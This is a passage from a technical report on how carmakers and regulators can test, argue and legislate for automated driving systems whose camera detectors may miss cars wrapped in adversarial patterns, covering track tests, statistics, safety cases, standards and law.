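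Tests with a real wrapped car can cover part of what the dummy misses. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage* printed its camouflage from a flat map of the bodywork and stuck it to a full-size Audi. In the earlier example at 100 km/h, the tracker must confirm the stopped car by 78 m, so testers need no confirmation data from closer range. If a robot has the brakes fully on at 75 m, the vehicle stops about 11 m short of the car. Testers can therefore use the real car to measure confirmation distances and keep the dummy for measuring impact speeds.

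### Monitoring in service

Only vehicles in traffic can encounter patterns that the maker's own team didn't think of. To find these patterns, staff can look for wraps in images from the late first detections already mentioned, and from moments when camera and lidar disagreed or a supervising driver braked hard for something the system had not detected.

Monitoring provides the only direct estimate of exposure, but it is a poor way to discover that the system is unsafe because the first clear evidence may be a crash. A camera-only vehicle that never detects a wrapped car parked beside its lane will drive past and record nothing unusual, so a clean log may hide missed detections.

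### What to measure

The main measurement is the margin between the distance at which the tracker confirms the car and the distance at which it has to. If $d_c$ is the confirmation distance, *d* the critical distance and *s* the distance the vehicle covers before its brakes take effect, the margin is

$$m = d_c - (d + s)$$

A negative margin means a collision unless something else triggers the brakes. Testers should report every run, or at least the worst few, because an average can hide failures. If the tracker confirms the car at 98 m in eight runs and at 60 m in two, the average is 90 m, well above the required 78 m, but the vehicle still crashes in two of the ten runs.

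Impact speed distinguishes a bump from a fatal crash. Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme that gives new cars their star ratings, already scores impact speed in steps. Under its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), a car approaching a stationary motorcycle dummy at 60 km/h gets full credit if it avoids contact, three quarters if it hits at up to 10 km/h, half at up to 20, a quarter at up to 30, and none above that. The laboratory logs positions to within 3 cm at least 100 times a second, which is accurate enough to measure the margin as well.

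The third measurement is false braking. A vehicle that brakes for anything visually striking would pass every test with a patterned car but be dangerous with a lorry behind it. The testers should therefore drive past wrapped cars parked beside the lane, vans with bright advertising, bridges and metal plates, and count how often the vehicle brakes. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a November 2026 article in a truckers' magazine, includes truckers' reports of emergency braking triggered by things as ordinary as an overpass's shadow or guardrails on a bend. US investigators have 18 complaints about certain Freightliner trucks braking for no actual obstacle, in some cases stopping completely in the travel lane.

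### Two controls

Every test needs an unwrapped car, to show how often the system fails without a wrap. It also needs a car with an equally conspicuous wrap that was not optimised to fool the detector, with the same film, colours and coverage. One way to make this wrap is to cut the optimised pattern into tiles and shuffle them, using tiles small enough to break up the shapes that fool the detector.

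Suppose the tracker confirms the car too late in 2 of 100 approaches when the car is plain, 12 of 100 when it has the shuffled wrap and 60 of 100 when it has the computed one. The film and loud colours then add about 10 percentage points to the failure rate, and the computed arrangement adds another 48. If the tracker had been late 55 times with the shuffled wrap, the driving system would have a much more common problem, because it would miss many brightly coloured vans with no adversarial pattern. The maker would then need more varied training pictures before a defence against attacks.

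The top test speed should also be one from which the vehicle reliably stops for a plain car. NHTSA's press release of 24 November 2026, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, reports that in preliminary tests of model-year 2025 cars, emergency braking had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. If a vehicle hits the plain dummy in half its runs at some speed, a pattern can hardly make the result much worse, and the test would reveal little about the pattern.

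### Choosing which runs to make

Suppose a manufacturer tests five patterns at three speeds, in three light conditions (noon, dusk and street lamps), with four sensor settings (camera alone, camera with radar, camera with lidar, and all three), ten times each. That makes 5 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 10 = 1,800 runs. Adding the two controls makes seven covers and 2,520 runs. At ten minutes a run, testing one software version would take 420 hours, or more than ten working weeks.

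Most of those runs are unnecessary. The vehicle can record all its sensors during a single approach, and the testers can replay the recording through the software with the radar or lidar data removed, which eliminates the factor of four. The replay is valid only until the recorded vehicle reacts, so the vehicle has to hold its speed until the critical distance.

The testers can also start with only the highest speed, since lower speeds usually leave a larger margin. But they still need a few runs at lower speeds, because some patterns work only at close range, where a slow vehicle still has time to stop and a fast one doesn't.

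| Step | Runs |
| --- | --- |
| Full grid, five patterns | 1,800 |
| Full grid with both controls | 2,520 |
| Replay the sensor settings from recordings | 630 |
| Highest speed only | 210 |
| Add spot checks at lower speeds | 250 |
| Add 300 braking runs with the worst combination | 550 |

The 550 runs take about 92 hours. The 210 runs are only for finding the combination of pattern, light and sensors with the smallest margin, and ten repeats are barely enough for that. Suppose one pattern causes late confirmation in two runs of ten and another in five. Even if the patterns were equally good, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in three. The confirmation distances give more information than a count of late ones, so the testers should rank the combinations by distance and include any near-ties in the last stage.

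### What clean runs prove

If the vehicle hits the dummy with probability *p* in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a collision is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation is poor for very small *n* and good once *n* reaches about 30.

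| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the collision rate |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,800 | 0.17% |

Ten runs without a collision are therefore compatible with a vehicle that hits the car one time in four, so it is better to do 300 runs of the worst combination than ten runs of each of many combinations. One collision in the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

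The same rule applies to the other measurements. To show that a vehicle makes fewer than one needless emergency stop per 10,000 km, the maker has to drive it about 30,000 km without one. If a fleet's logs contain 10,000 encounters with stopped cars and staff find no patterned cars among them, patterned cars make up at most about 0.03% of such encounters, assuming the staff would have recognised one.

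Track runs are rarely independent, because runs on the same afternoon share the same sun, creases in the cover and tyre temperature. If runs come in batches of ten and the correlation within a batch is 0.5, then 300 runs are equivalent to about 300/(1 + 9 × 0.5) = 55 independent ones, and the bound is about 5%. Spreading the runs over more days and printing the cover more than once helps more than repeating runs under the same conditions.

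There is a worse problem, which no number of repeats will fix. The bound applies to whatever the testers sampled. Imagine 1,000 possible patterns, of which one hides the car every time and 999 never do. If the testers draw a pattern at random for each of 300 runs, they have a 74% chance of seeing no collision at all. Their bound of 1% would be correct, because the true average is 0.1%. But someone who has found the one working pattern and wraps a car in it causes a collision on every approach. The testers have bounded

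$$\bar p=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i \qquad\text{and the opponent gets}\qquad \max_i\, p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the collision rate with pattern *i* and *K* the number of patterns. Random sampling is a reasonable model of owners who buy a privacy wrap without thinking about driving systems. It is no model at all of someone who searches for the pattern that works, and 300 clean runs with the worst of five patterns say nothing about a sixth.

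### Testers who aim at the system

Finding the maximum requires searching for it. In adaptive testing, a team with access to the actual system, including the network's weights, the tracker's settings and the rules for combining sensors, computes patterns to make it fail. *MetAdv* includes adaptive testing in its platform, generating test cases for the particular system under test. Adaptive tests can give much worse results than ordinary ones, as they did for the masking defence NAPGuard.

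The team should test patterns against the whole processing chain, including patterns that shift the stickered vehicle's apparent position. Lowering the detector's score does not count as a success if the system still confirms the vehicle at the same distance. If one network combines camera and lidar data, the team should also look for a common-cause failure there.

No search can prove that a working pattern doesn't exist, so the claim has to come with a budget fixed before the work begins. The budget covers what the team knows, which parts of the car it can cover, how much computing it can use, how many covers it can print and how many days it has on the track. A maker could then say, for example, that a team with full access, 2,000 GPU hours and three printed covers never reduced the confirmation distance below 90 m at 100 km/h.

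The team should also plot the smallest confirmation distance found so far against the effort spent. If the curve was still falling when the money ran out, the 90 m figure depends more on the budget than on the vehicle. A search can also fail because its method is faulty. An easy check is to let the team alter the entire camera image without limits. If it still can't hide the car, the method is almost certainly at fault.

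A second team without access should attack the same vehicle using only public detectors. Its results are closer to what the maker can expect from privacy wraps, and the difference between the two teams' results shows how much the maker is relying on secrecy. Both teams have to keep their best patterns confidential.

These test results soon go out of date. A software release changes the network's weights, so a pattern computed against the old version may fail against the new one only because nobody has adjusted it. The testers can first run the old patterns in simulation, which takes an afternoon, but they then have to search for new patterns against the new weights. A maker that releases software every month will probably not repeat the full track programme each time. It could repeat the search in simulation for every release and return to the track when the margin shrinks or the sensors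 change.

### Current tests of emergency braking

None of the three main braking tests in Europe and the United States includes a track test with an adversarial pattern or any deliberately unusual wrap.

| Test | Requirement for a stopped car | Target | Unusual appearance | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Euro NCAP | Scores braking from 10–50 km/h, and warning or braking from 60–80 km/h | Soft dummy (ISO 19206-3) | Maker's field data only | In use since January 2026; a rating, not a law |
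| UN Regulation 152 | No contact up to about 40 km/h; from 60 km/h, impact at no more than 35 km/h | Mass-produced saloon or equivalent soft dummy | None | In force; the EU requires emergency braking on new cars |
| US FMVSS 127 | No contact up to 62 mph (100 km/h) | Soft dummy | None | Final rule, compliance due September 2029; proposal to delay to 2031 |

Euro NCAP comes closest to this kind of testing. Palao, Schram and colleagues explain in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that systems tuned to narrow test conditions can score well and then perform worse under small, realistic variations. The programme therefore widened its tests for 2026. The scenario in which a car brakes in front of the test vehicle used to have four test cases and now has eleven speed combinations at seven impact positions. About 80% of the score comes from the standard cases,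 10% from harder ones and 10% from "robustness layers", which add variations such as a target at an angle, darkness or glare.

One of these layers is the target's appearance, which the protocol describes as the same type of road user with a different colour, accessories or shape. An adversarial wrap would arguably fit that description. But the maker supports its claim with data from real driving, and the laboratory runs no verification test, so if the fleet has never encountered a patterned car, there is no data on one. The only example for cars in the working draft that Palao and colleagues reproduce is "dark color". Appearance also contributes only about 1.3% of the score in the stopped-car scenario, where eight layers share 0.15 of 1.5 points.

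Test tracks also offer easier conditions than roads. Euro NCAP's daylight tests require at least 2,000 lux, no strong shadows across the test area and no driving towards or away from direct sun. The background must be plain, with nothing shaped like a vehicle. These rules make results comparable between laboratories, but the tests would miss a pattern that works only in low sun.

The American standard, FMVSS 127, is the most demanding of the three at high speed and the least settled. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the 2024 rule requires vehicles to avoid hitting a car ahead at up to 62 mph and to brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision is imminent. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February 2025. NHTSA's November 2026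 proposal would give large carmakers until September 2031 to comply and small ones until September 2032. The delay is not yet final, and the public has 60 days to comment.

Carmakers and safety groups disagree about the delay. The Alliance told Reuters that, without substantial changes, the standard would make cars brake unpredictably (Reuters report carried in French by Boursorama, *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*). *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the delay unnecessary and finds it odd that the same department is speeding up the deployment of self-driving vehicles. NHTSA has asked for data on false braking, so the final rule may change in that respect, but its announcement does not address the appearance of the car ahead.

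Adding one patterned dummy to these tests would have limited value. Once the pattern was public, makers could train their detectors on it, and a pass would show only that they had. If the pattern wasn't designed against a particular vehicle, the test would also measure only whether a general pattern transfers to that vehicle. Euro NCAP's existing procedure is a better model. The maker predicts its vehicle's performance in every cell of a grid, and the laboratory checks a few cells at random, including three in the standard stopped-car tests. Three clean runs provide almost no statistical evidence. However, a maker that simply declared its predictions loses a third of the score for those standard tests if one check fails, and all of it if two do. For hidden vehicles, the maker could submit the results of its adaptive tests, and the laboratory could check them with a few covers of its own design,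 kept secret until the day of the test.

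## What a safety case must show, and what standards and law require

A carmaker that has tested its vehicle against cars hidden by stickers has to decide which of its engineers should act on the results. Carmakers usually have separate safety and cybersecurity teams that follow different standards, and a sticker on someone else's car isn't clearly either team's responsibility.

### Safety or security

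ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, but a detector that misses a patterned car has no fault. Two other standards are more relevant. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. ISO/SAE 21434 (ISO, 2021) covers cybersecurity.

ISO 21448 has two terms that describe this kind of failure. A performance insufficiency is a limit on the system's technical capability, and a triggering condition is the circumstance that turns this limit into dangerous behaviour. In the standard's example, an emergency-braking system mistakes a road sign for a car and brakes on a highway. With a patterned car, the system instead misses a car that is there. The detector's weakness is then the insufficiency, and the wrap is the triggering condition. The standard also explicitly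 covers the shortcomings of AI algorithms and the effects of other road users on the vehicle.

However, ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, and it assigns attacks on a vehicle's security weaknesses to ISO/SAE 21434. Its definition of misuse also leaves out any use of the system that is meant to cause harm. So where a pattern belongs depends on why it is on the car:

| Reason for the pattern | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 | ISO/SAE 21434 |
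| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The owner wants privacy or likes the look | Doesn't apply, because nothing is faulty | Applies, because the car is part of the vehicle's surroundings | Probably doesn't apply, because nobody is attacking the vehicle |
| Someone wants a vehicle to crash | Doesn't apply, because nothing is faulty | Excludes it as a cybersecurity threat | Applies if the maker treats the camera's view as a way into the system |

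ISO/SAE 21434 applies to the electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, including their components and interfaces. The camera is one of these components, but a sticker attack doesn't tamper with it, and it records the scene accurately. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) describes the standard as a guide to managing security risk during development, with specific attacks out of scope. A security team can therefore comply with the standard without considering stickers on other cars.

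Each team can then leave deliberate patterns to the other, a gap in which nobody measures how often the vehicle misses a patterned car.

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, closed this gap by putting the same camera-based perception module through both the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 and the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434. One threat they assessed is a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network treat the road as empty. They rated its impact high because it could cause a crash, its feasibility medium because the attacker has to get physically close, and the overall risk high.

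These ratings are expert judgements, and the feasibility rating is open to question. Getting close to a car is easy, but finding a pattern that works on a detector the attacker has never seen is hard, as the 28 failures in 30 combinations of sign attack and production car suggest. The module also receives only camera images, so the analysis excludes any protection from lidar. In a vehicle with an independent lidar, causing the missed detection would be just as feasible, but causing a crash would be less feasible.

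A maker could divide responsibility for adversarial patterns between its safety and security teams according to their expertise. The safety team would establish what the vehicle does when its camera misses a car, whatever the cause. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation* uses the SOTIF process this way, by assuming that an attack has compromised some sensors and working out which parts of the system then fail. The security team would estimate how hard it is to produce a working pattern and compute the adaptive attacks. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (2025) notes that researchers usually treat adversarial patterns as a cybersecurity topic, but argues that SOTIF work should also consider them. It adds that patterns that work on many images could stand in for bad weather or sensor failure in tests.

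### Standards for machine learning and driverless vehicles

Three newer documents go further into machine learning or driverless operation. One is ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), which extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to cover wrong outputs from AI components, such as a missed car. It sets out how to derive safety requirements for a network, manage its training data, test it and build an argument that it is safe enough. It leaves hazard analysis to the older standards. It gives no detailed product requirements, because applications vary widely and the technology changes quickly.

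This makes it hard to say what miss rate would be acceptable. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It argues that nobody has done this for Level 3 systems. A maker can therefore use ISO/PAS 8800 to show that its detector misses fewer than 10% of patterned cars, but it has to get the 10% limit from another source.

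ISO/TS 5083, which ISO (2025) published for Level 3 and 4 vehicles, is a more likely place to find it. The document covers the safety case for the whole driving system, including how to set criteria for acceptable risk and check them by calculating collision rates. It also covers cybersecurity monitoring once the vehicles are on the road, though ISO describes its treatment of cybersecurity as an outline.

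UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, comes closest to covering a sticker that someone applies on purpose. Its scope clause, reproduced in the web store of the American standards institute ANSI, requires a security plan in general terms but leaves the details of information security to other standards. The clause does cover foreseeable misuse and abuse, and physical attacks. A longer list of topics on the engineering site GlobalSpec includes malicious physical acts by other road users and biased or incomplete training data. The clause's example of a physical attack is damage to a sensor, so a maker could argue that a sticker on another car doesn't count. That argument would be weak, because Pavlitska and colleagues count adversarial weaknesses among the problems that UL 4600 names.

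UL 4600 also requires a maker that claims acceptable perception to support the claim with at least the rates of missed objects and false detections, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which used the version of the standard put to a vote. A maker could meet that requirement with data from ordinary traffic alone. To cover hidden cars, it would have to report the rates for patterned cars separately, since a few hundred of them would barely change an average over millions of ordinary ones.

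### A short safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A top claim for hidden cars might read as follows:

*On mapped motorways, at up to 100 km/h and outside snow and dense fog, printed patterns on other cars cause fewer than one expected crash in ten years across the fleet.*

The first half of the claim states the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. If a maker limited this domain to roads where no car carries an adversarial pattern, the vehicle could not stay within it, because it doesn't detect the car that carries the pattern. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues more generally that a vehicle should respond with acceptable safety when an unforeseen condition forces it out of its domain at short notice.

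The rest of the argument follows from the four things that have to go wrong. If *N* is the number of encounters with patterned cars during the period, the expected number of crashes is

$$E = N\,p_1\,p_2\,p_3$$

Here $p_1$ is the chance that the pattern works on this vehicle's detector, $p_2$ the chance that the detector then keeps missing until it is too late to brake, and $p_3$ the chance that nothing else stops the vehicle. Because the terms multiply, a maker can accept a weak detector if the backup is strong enough.

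Each probability is conditional on the previous failures, which a safety case can easily overlook. Suppose a radar misses 10% of stopped cars, but the system ignores its stationary echoes unless the camera confirms them. If the camera has missed the car, $p_3$ is 100% rather than 10%.

| Subclaim | Evidence | What could defeat it | When to reopen it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The detector finds most patterned cars | Results of adaptive attacks within a stated budget | A better-funded attacker; a kind of pattern the testers didn't try | New detector software; a newly published attack |
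| The tracker confirms the car in time to brake | Confirmation distances from replays and track runs | Misses that last a whole approach; worn tyres or a wet road | New tracker settings; a higher top speed |
| Something else stops the vehicle if the camera misses the car | Runs in which engineers suppress the camera's detections | A rule that needs camera confirmation; a network shared by several sensors | A removed or replaced sensor; a new rule for combining them |
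| Encounters are rarer than a stated rate | Fleet images that staff have checked for wraps | Encounters that leave no record; a new fashion; someone who seeks out the fleet | Shops start selling wraps; the fleet enters a new city |

The entries in the third column are called defeaters, which are specific doubts that would make a claim fail if true. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) provides generic defeaters that reviewers can use to attack an argument, as well as templates for systems that change over time. A maker that lists defeaters must answer each one or admit that it remains open. For the first subclaim, the doubt about a better-funded attacker will always remain open.

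The runs with suppressed detections may provide the most useful evidence for their cost of any test in the table. Engineers delete the camera's box around a stopped car before it reaches the rest of the software, then check that the self-driving car still stops. These runs don't require a pattern, and the result holds for every pattern whose only effect is to make the camera miss the car, including those nobody has designed yet.

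Deleting the camera box doesn't reproduce the effect of some patterns, which shift a car's apparent position. It is also impossible if one network merges the camera and lidar data early, because there is no separate camera box to delete. Blacking out the camera image isn't equivalent, because a network may learn to ignore a blank image but still rely on a misleading one. A maker with such a network has to compute attacks against it.

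### A supervised camera-only car and a driverless car with lidar

For a camera-only car with driver assistance, the third subclaim depends mainly on the driver. The scope of UL 4600, as GlobalSpec reproduces it, excludes driver vigilance, and ISO/TS 5083 covers only Level 3 and above. ISO 21448 does apply, and treats a driver falling asleep at Level 2 as foreseeable misuse that the maker must consider.

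The maker would need evidence from real drivers. It could let people use the system on a closed track for an hour, so that they come to trust it, then put a soft dummy car in the lane and suppress the system's detection of it. The share of drivers who brake too late would be the estimate of $p_3$. A driver-monitoring camera would not give the same information, because a driver whose eyes are on the road can still brake too late.

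In a driverless vehicle with lidar, $p_3$ depends on how often the lidar fails and on how often one cause defeats both sensors. Engineers can test this without drivers, but the vehicle has no driver to compensate if they overlook a common cause.

The table uses made-up numbers. For simplicity, its first column combines $p_1$ and $p_2$.

| Vehicle | Camera confirms the patterned car too late | Nothing else stops the vehicle | Crashes per encounter |
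| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera-only, supervised | 60% | 5% (driver) | 3% |
| The same with a retrained detector | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Driverless with lidar | 60% | 2% | 1.2% |
| The same with a retrained detector | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| The same with fewer shared causes of failure and a better lidar | 10% | 0.2% | 0.02% |

On these numbers, a camera-only car with a retrained detector does better than a driverless car with lidar and an ordinary detector. Real numbers could easily reverse that order. For example, a driver looking at a phone might fail in half of all encounters, which would raise the camera-only car's figure from 3% to 30%.

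An unsupervised camera-only vehicle has neither a driver nor lidar to fall back on, so the evidence in its safety case would have to come from tests that attack the detector and the occupancy and depth estimates together.

### How small the crash probability has to be

ISO 21448 distinguishes the acceptance criterion, which is the level of risk a maker accepts, from the validation target, which is the test result the maker uses to argue that it has met that criterion. The top claim's limit of one expected crash in ten years is an acceptance criterion.

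Suppose the fleet drives 100 million miles a year and meets one patterned car per million miles. That makes 100 encounters a year and 1,000 in ten years, so the chance of a crash has to be below 1 in 1,000 per encounter. Only the last vehicle in the table above meets that limit.

The answer changes in direct proportion to the encounter rate. The last column gives the number of collision-free track runs needed to support each limit at 95% confidence, if the runs were independent and representative of real encounters.

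| Encounters | Number in ten years | Highest acceptable crash probability | Clean runs needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One per 100 million miles | 10 | 1 in 10 | about 30 |
| One per 10 million miles | 100 | 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| One per million miles | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| One per 100,000 miles | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

If each run takes ten minutes, 3,000 runs take 500 hours and 30,000 take more than half a year of driving around the clock. To meet the stricter limits, a maker would have to test the barriers separately. If 300 runs without a failure for each of two barriers show that each fails less than 1% of the time, the two together fail in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters. This holds only if the barriers fail independently, so the maker would have to rule out common causes of failure.

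If crashes happen independently, an expected value of one crash over the ten years means a 63% chance of at least one. A maker that wants a 95% chance of none needs a crash probability of about 1 in 20,000 per encounter.

A maker must also define "encounter" carefully. If a vehicle must slow for another car about once a mile, one encounter per million miles means that one car in a million carries a pattern, or roughly 300 cars in the United States. If only cars stopped in a lane open to traffic count, and a vehicle meets one every 1,000 miles, the same rate means that one car in a thousand carries a pattern, or about 300,000. The broader definition includes many easy cases, such as a car that the tracker confirmed long ago, so the maker must use the same definition for the encounter rate and the crash probability.

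Whether one crash in ten years is acceptable depends on the total risk allowed. EU Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, sets an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation for all causes together. At an average of 25 mph, driving 100 million miles a year takes 4 million hours, so the limit allows 0.4 deaths a year, or 4 in ten years. If one in ten crashes with a hidden car killed someone, one such crash would account for 0.1 expected deaths, or 2.5% of the ten-year allowance. That seems a large share for such a rare situation, since the rest has to cover pedestrians, junctions, bad weather and all other hazards.

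All these calculations assume chance encounters, but someone who wants a crash can arrange the encounter. If the average crash probability is 1 in 2,000 per encounter, the 1,000 chance encounters cause 0.5 expected crashes in ten years. If one person then studies the vehicle and finds a pattern, a road and a time of day that cause a crash half the time, a single attempt adds another 0.5 expected crashes and uses up the rest of the budget.

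Past data gives little warning of an attack. Ten years without one could mean that nobody has tried, and the first success would show others that it can work. A maker can still state which attacks its adaptive tests failed to achieve within their budget, and it can limit how long a working pattern remains useful. If a fix takes a month, roughly as long as Waymo's did after the towed-pickup collisions, an attacker who could cause one crash a week would cause about four before the fix. This figure is more useful for planning than any estimate of how many attackers exist.

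### The law at the end of 2026

None of the main vehicle regulations in Europe, the United States, Britain or China appears to require a specific test for adversarial patterns on other cars. The regulations differ in how far their general duties cover such patterns.

| Rule | Whether it binds makers | Whether it reaches a pattern on another car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UN Regulation 155, cybersecurity | Yes, in the EU and other places that apply it | Arguably, though it concerns threats to the vehicle's electronics |
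| UN Regulation 185, automated driving | Not yet; probably from early 2027, where countries apply it | Yes, through the general duty to avoid unreasonable risk |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, fully automated vehicles | Yes, for type approval | Yes, through general safety requirements |
| EU AI Act | Only indirectly for vehicles | It mentions adversarial examples, but that duty doesn't apply directly to vehicles |
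| NHTSA cybersecurity guidance | No | Yes, as one kind of sensor manipulation |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Britain) | Yes, though the full scheme is not yet running | Yes, through its general safety standard |
| GB 44495-2024 (China), cybersecurity | Yes, for new vehicle types since January 2026 | Probably not |

UN Regulation 155 requires vehicle makers to have a system for managing cybersecurity risk. The certification company TÜV NORD explains in *ISO/SAE 21434* that makers can use the standard of that name to demonstrate compliance, so the doubts about the standard's scope also apply to legal compliance. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components. Its list of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, but the example is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor, which requires access to the victim's vehicle.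 An authority could reasonably ask a maker about stickers on other cars, but it could also approve a vehicle without asking.

UN Regulation 185 offers a better route because it applies whether or not the cause is an attack. The UN's vehicle forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show, through a safety case and a safety management system, that their driving system poses no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists cars, buses and lorries among the vehicles the regulation covers. A known way to hide a car from the camera clearly bears on whether the risk is unreasonable, but how much evidence authorities will demand won't be clear until they have judged some safety cases. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN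 Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and warns against treating them as a definitive validation of the technology.

The forum also adopted a parallel global technical regulation for countries such as the United States and China, which don't take part in the type-approval agreement behind Regulation 185. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains that the regulation takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking, so its adoption in Geneva places no new duty on American manufacturers.

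Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts products under the EU's vehicle type-approval laws from most of the Act, so two of the technical papers overstate its reach. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) says the Act treats many driving components as high-risk AI systems, and Pavlitska and colleagues use automated driving as an example of an application to which its robustness duties apply. The exemption covers Article 15, which would fit the problem of hidden cars well because it requires high-risk systems to withstand inputs designed to make a model err, and names adversarial examples. The Act does oblige the European Commission to take such requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Until it does, Regulation 2022/1426 is the more relevant EU law for a driverless car.

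In the United States, NHTSA's 2022 cybersecurity guidance recommends that makers consider manipulation of sensor signals, such as altered road signs, blinded cameras, and spoofed lidar or radar. It also mentions provoking false positives in machine learning. A hidden car is a false negative, but a maker that took the advice seriously would very likely consider those too. The guidance is voluntary, but makers must recall vehicles with a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk. It is unclear whether susceptibility to a rare printed pattern would count as such a defect.

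Britain's Automated Vehicles Act may be the strictest of these laws on this point. It requires safety principles under which self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, who see a wrapped car without difficulty. A maker could argue that the comparison applies to driving as a whole, and that its vehicle makes up for occasionally missing a hidden car by avoiding crashes caused by drunkenness or tiredness. The Act allows that argument. The government planned to bring the full scheme into operation only in late 2027.

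China's mandatory cybersecurity standard focuses on external connections, communications, software updates and data, and a sticker attack involves none of these. Driverless and Level 3 vehicles also need official permission under pilot programmes, in which the authorities can ask for further evidence.

Most of these rules concern self-driving systems, so fewer apply to a camera-only car with driver assistance. UN Regulation 171, on driver-assistance systems, requires such a car to check that the driver stays engaged, and Regulation 155 also applies. Neither Regulation 185 nor the British authorisation scheme covers a car whose driver must supervise it.

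### Reporting after approval

Most reporting duties begin after a crash. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* describes NHTSA's Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes promptly for both self-driving and driver-assistance systems. A driver-assistance crash can qualify if the system was in use within 30 seconds before impact, even if the driver took over at the last moment. The report need not include evidence that the detector missed the other car or that the other car had a wrap.

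In Europe, Regulation 2022/1426 requires makers to report safety-related occurrences in service. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reports that the new UN framework also requires monitoring after deployment. UN Regulation 155 requires makers to report the results of their cybersecurity monitoring, including new attacks, at least once a year. A maker that finds that its vehicles fail to detect cars with privacy wraps might not regard this as an attack and might therefore leave it out of the report.

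Investigators depend on the data the vehicle stores. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the final changes to UN Regulation 185 in June included its specifications for data recording. The detector's output from the seconds before impact would be most useful if it included boxes below the confidence threshold. A score that stays around 0.4 until impact points to a weak detection, which a patterned panel could have caused. If the vehicle records only the final list of objects, both a hidden car and a software crash could appear as an empty lane.

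Older vehicles are a particular problem because people may drive them for years after the maker ends cybersecurity support. Under ISO/SAE 21434, makers are expected to manage vulnerabilities only until that support ends. The detector then stays the same while designers of adversarial patterns keep improving them, and there may be nobody collecting the vehicle's data.

A robotaxi's lidar might trigger full braking a few metres from a wrapped car that the camera never detected. Near misses like this could reveal the problem earlier than crashes. ISO/PAS 8800 covers collecting such field data and periodically reviewing the safety argument. But NHTSA's Standing General Order concerns crashes, so the maker may never have to report an incident in which the vehicle stops in time.
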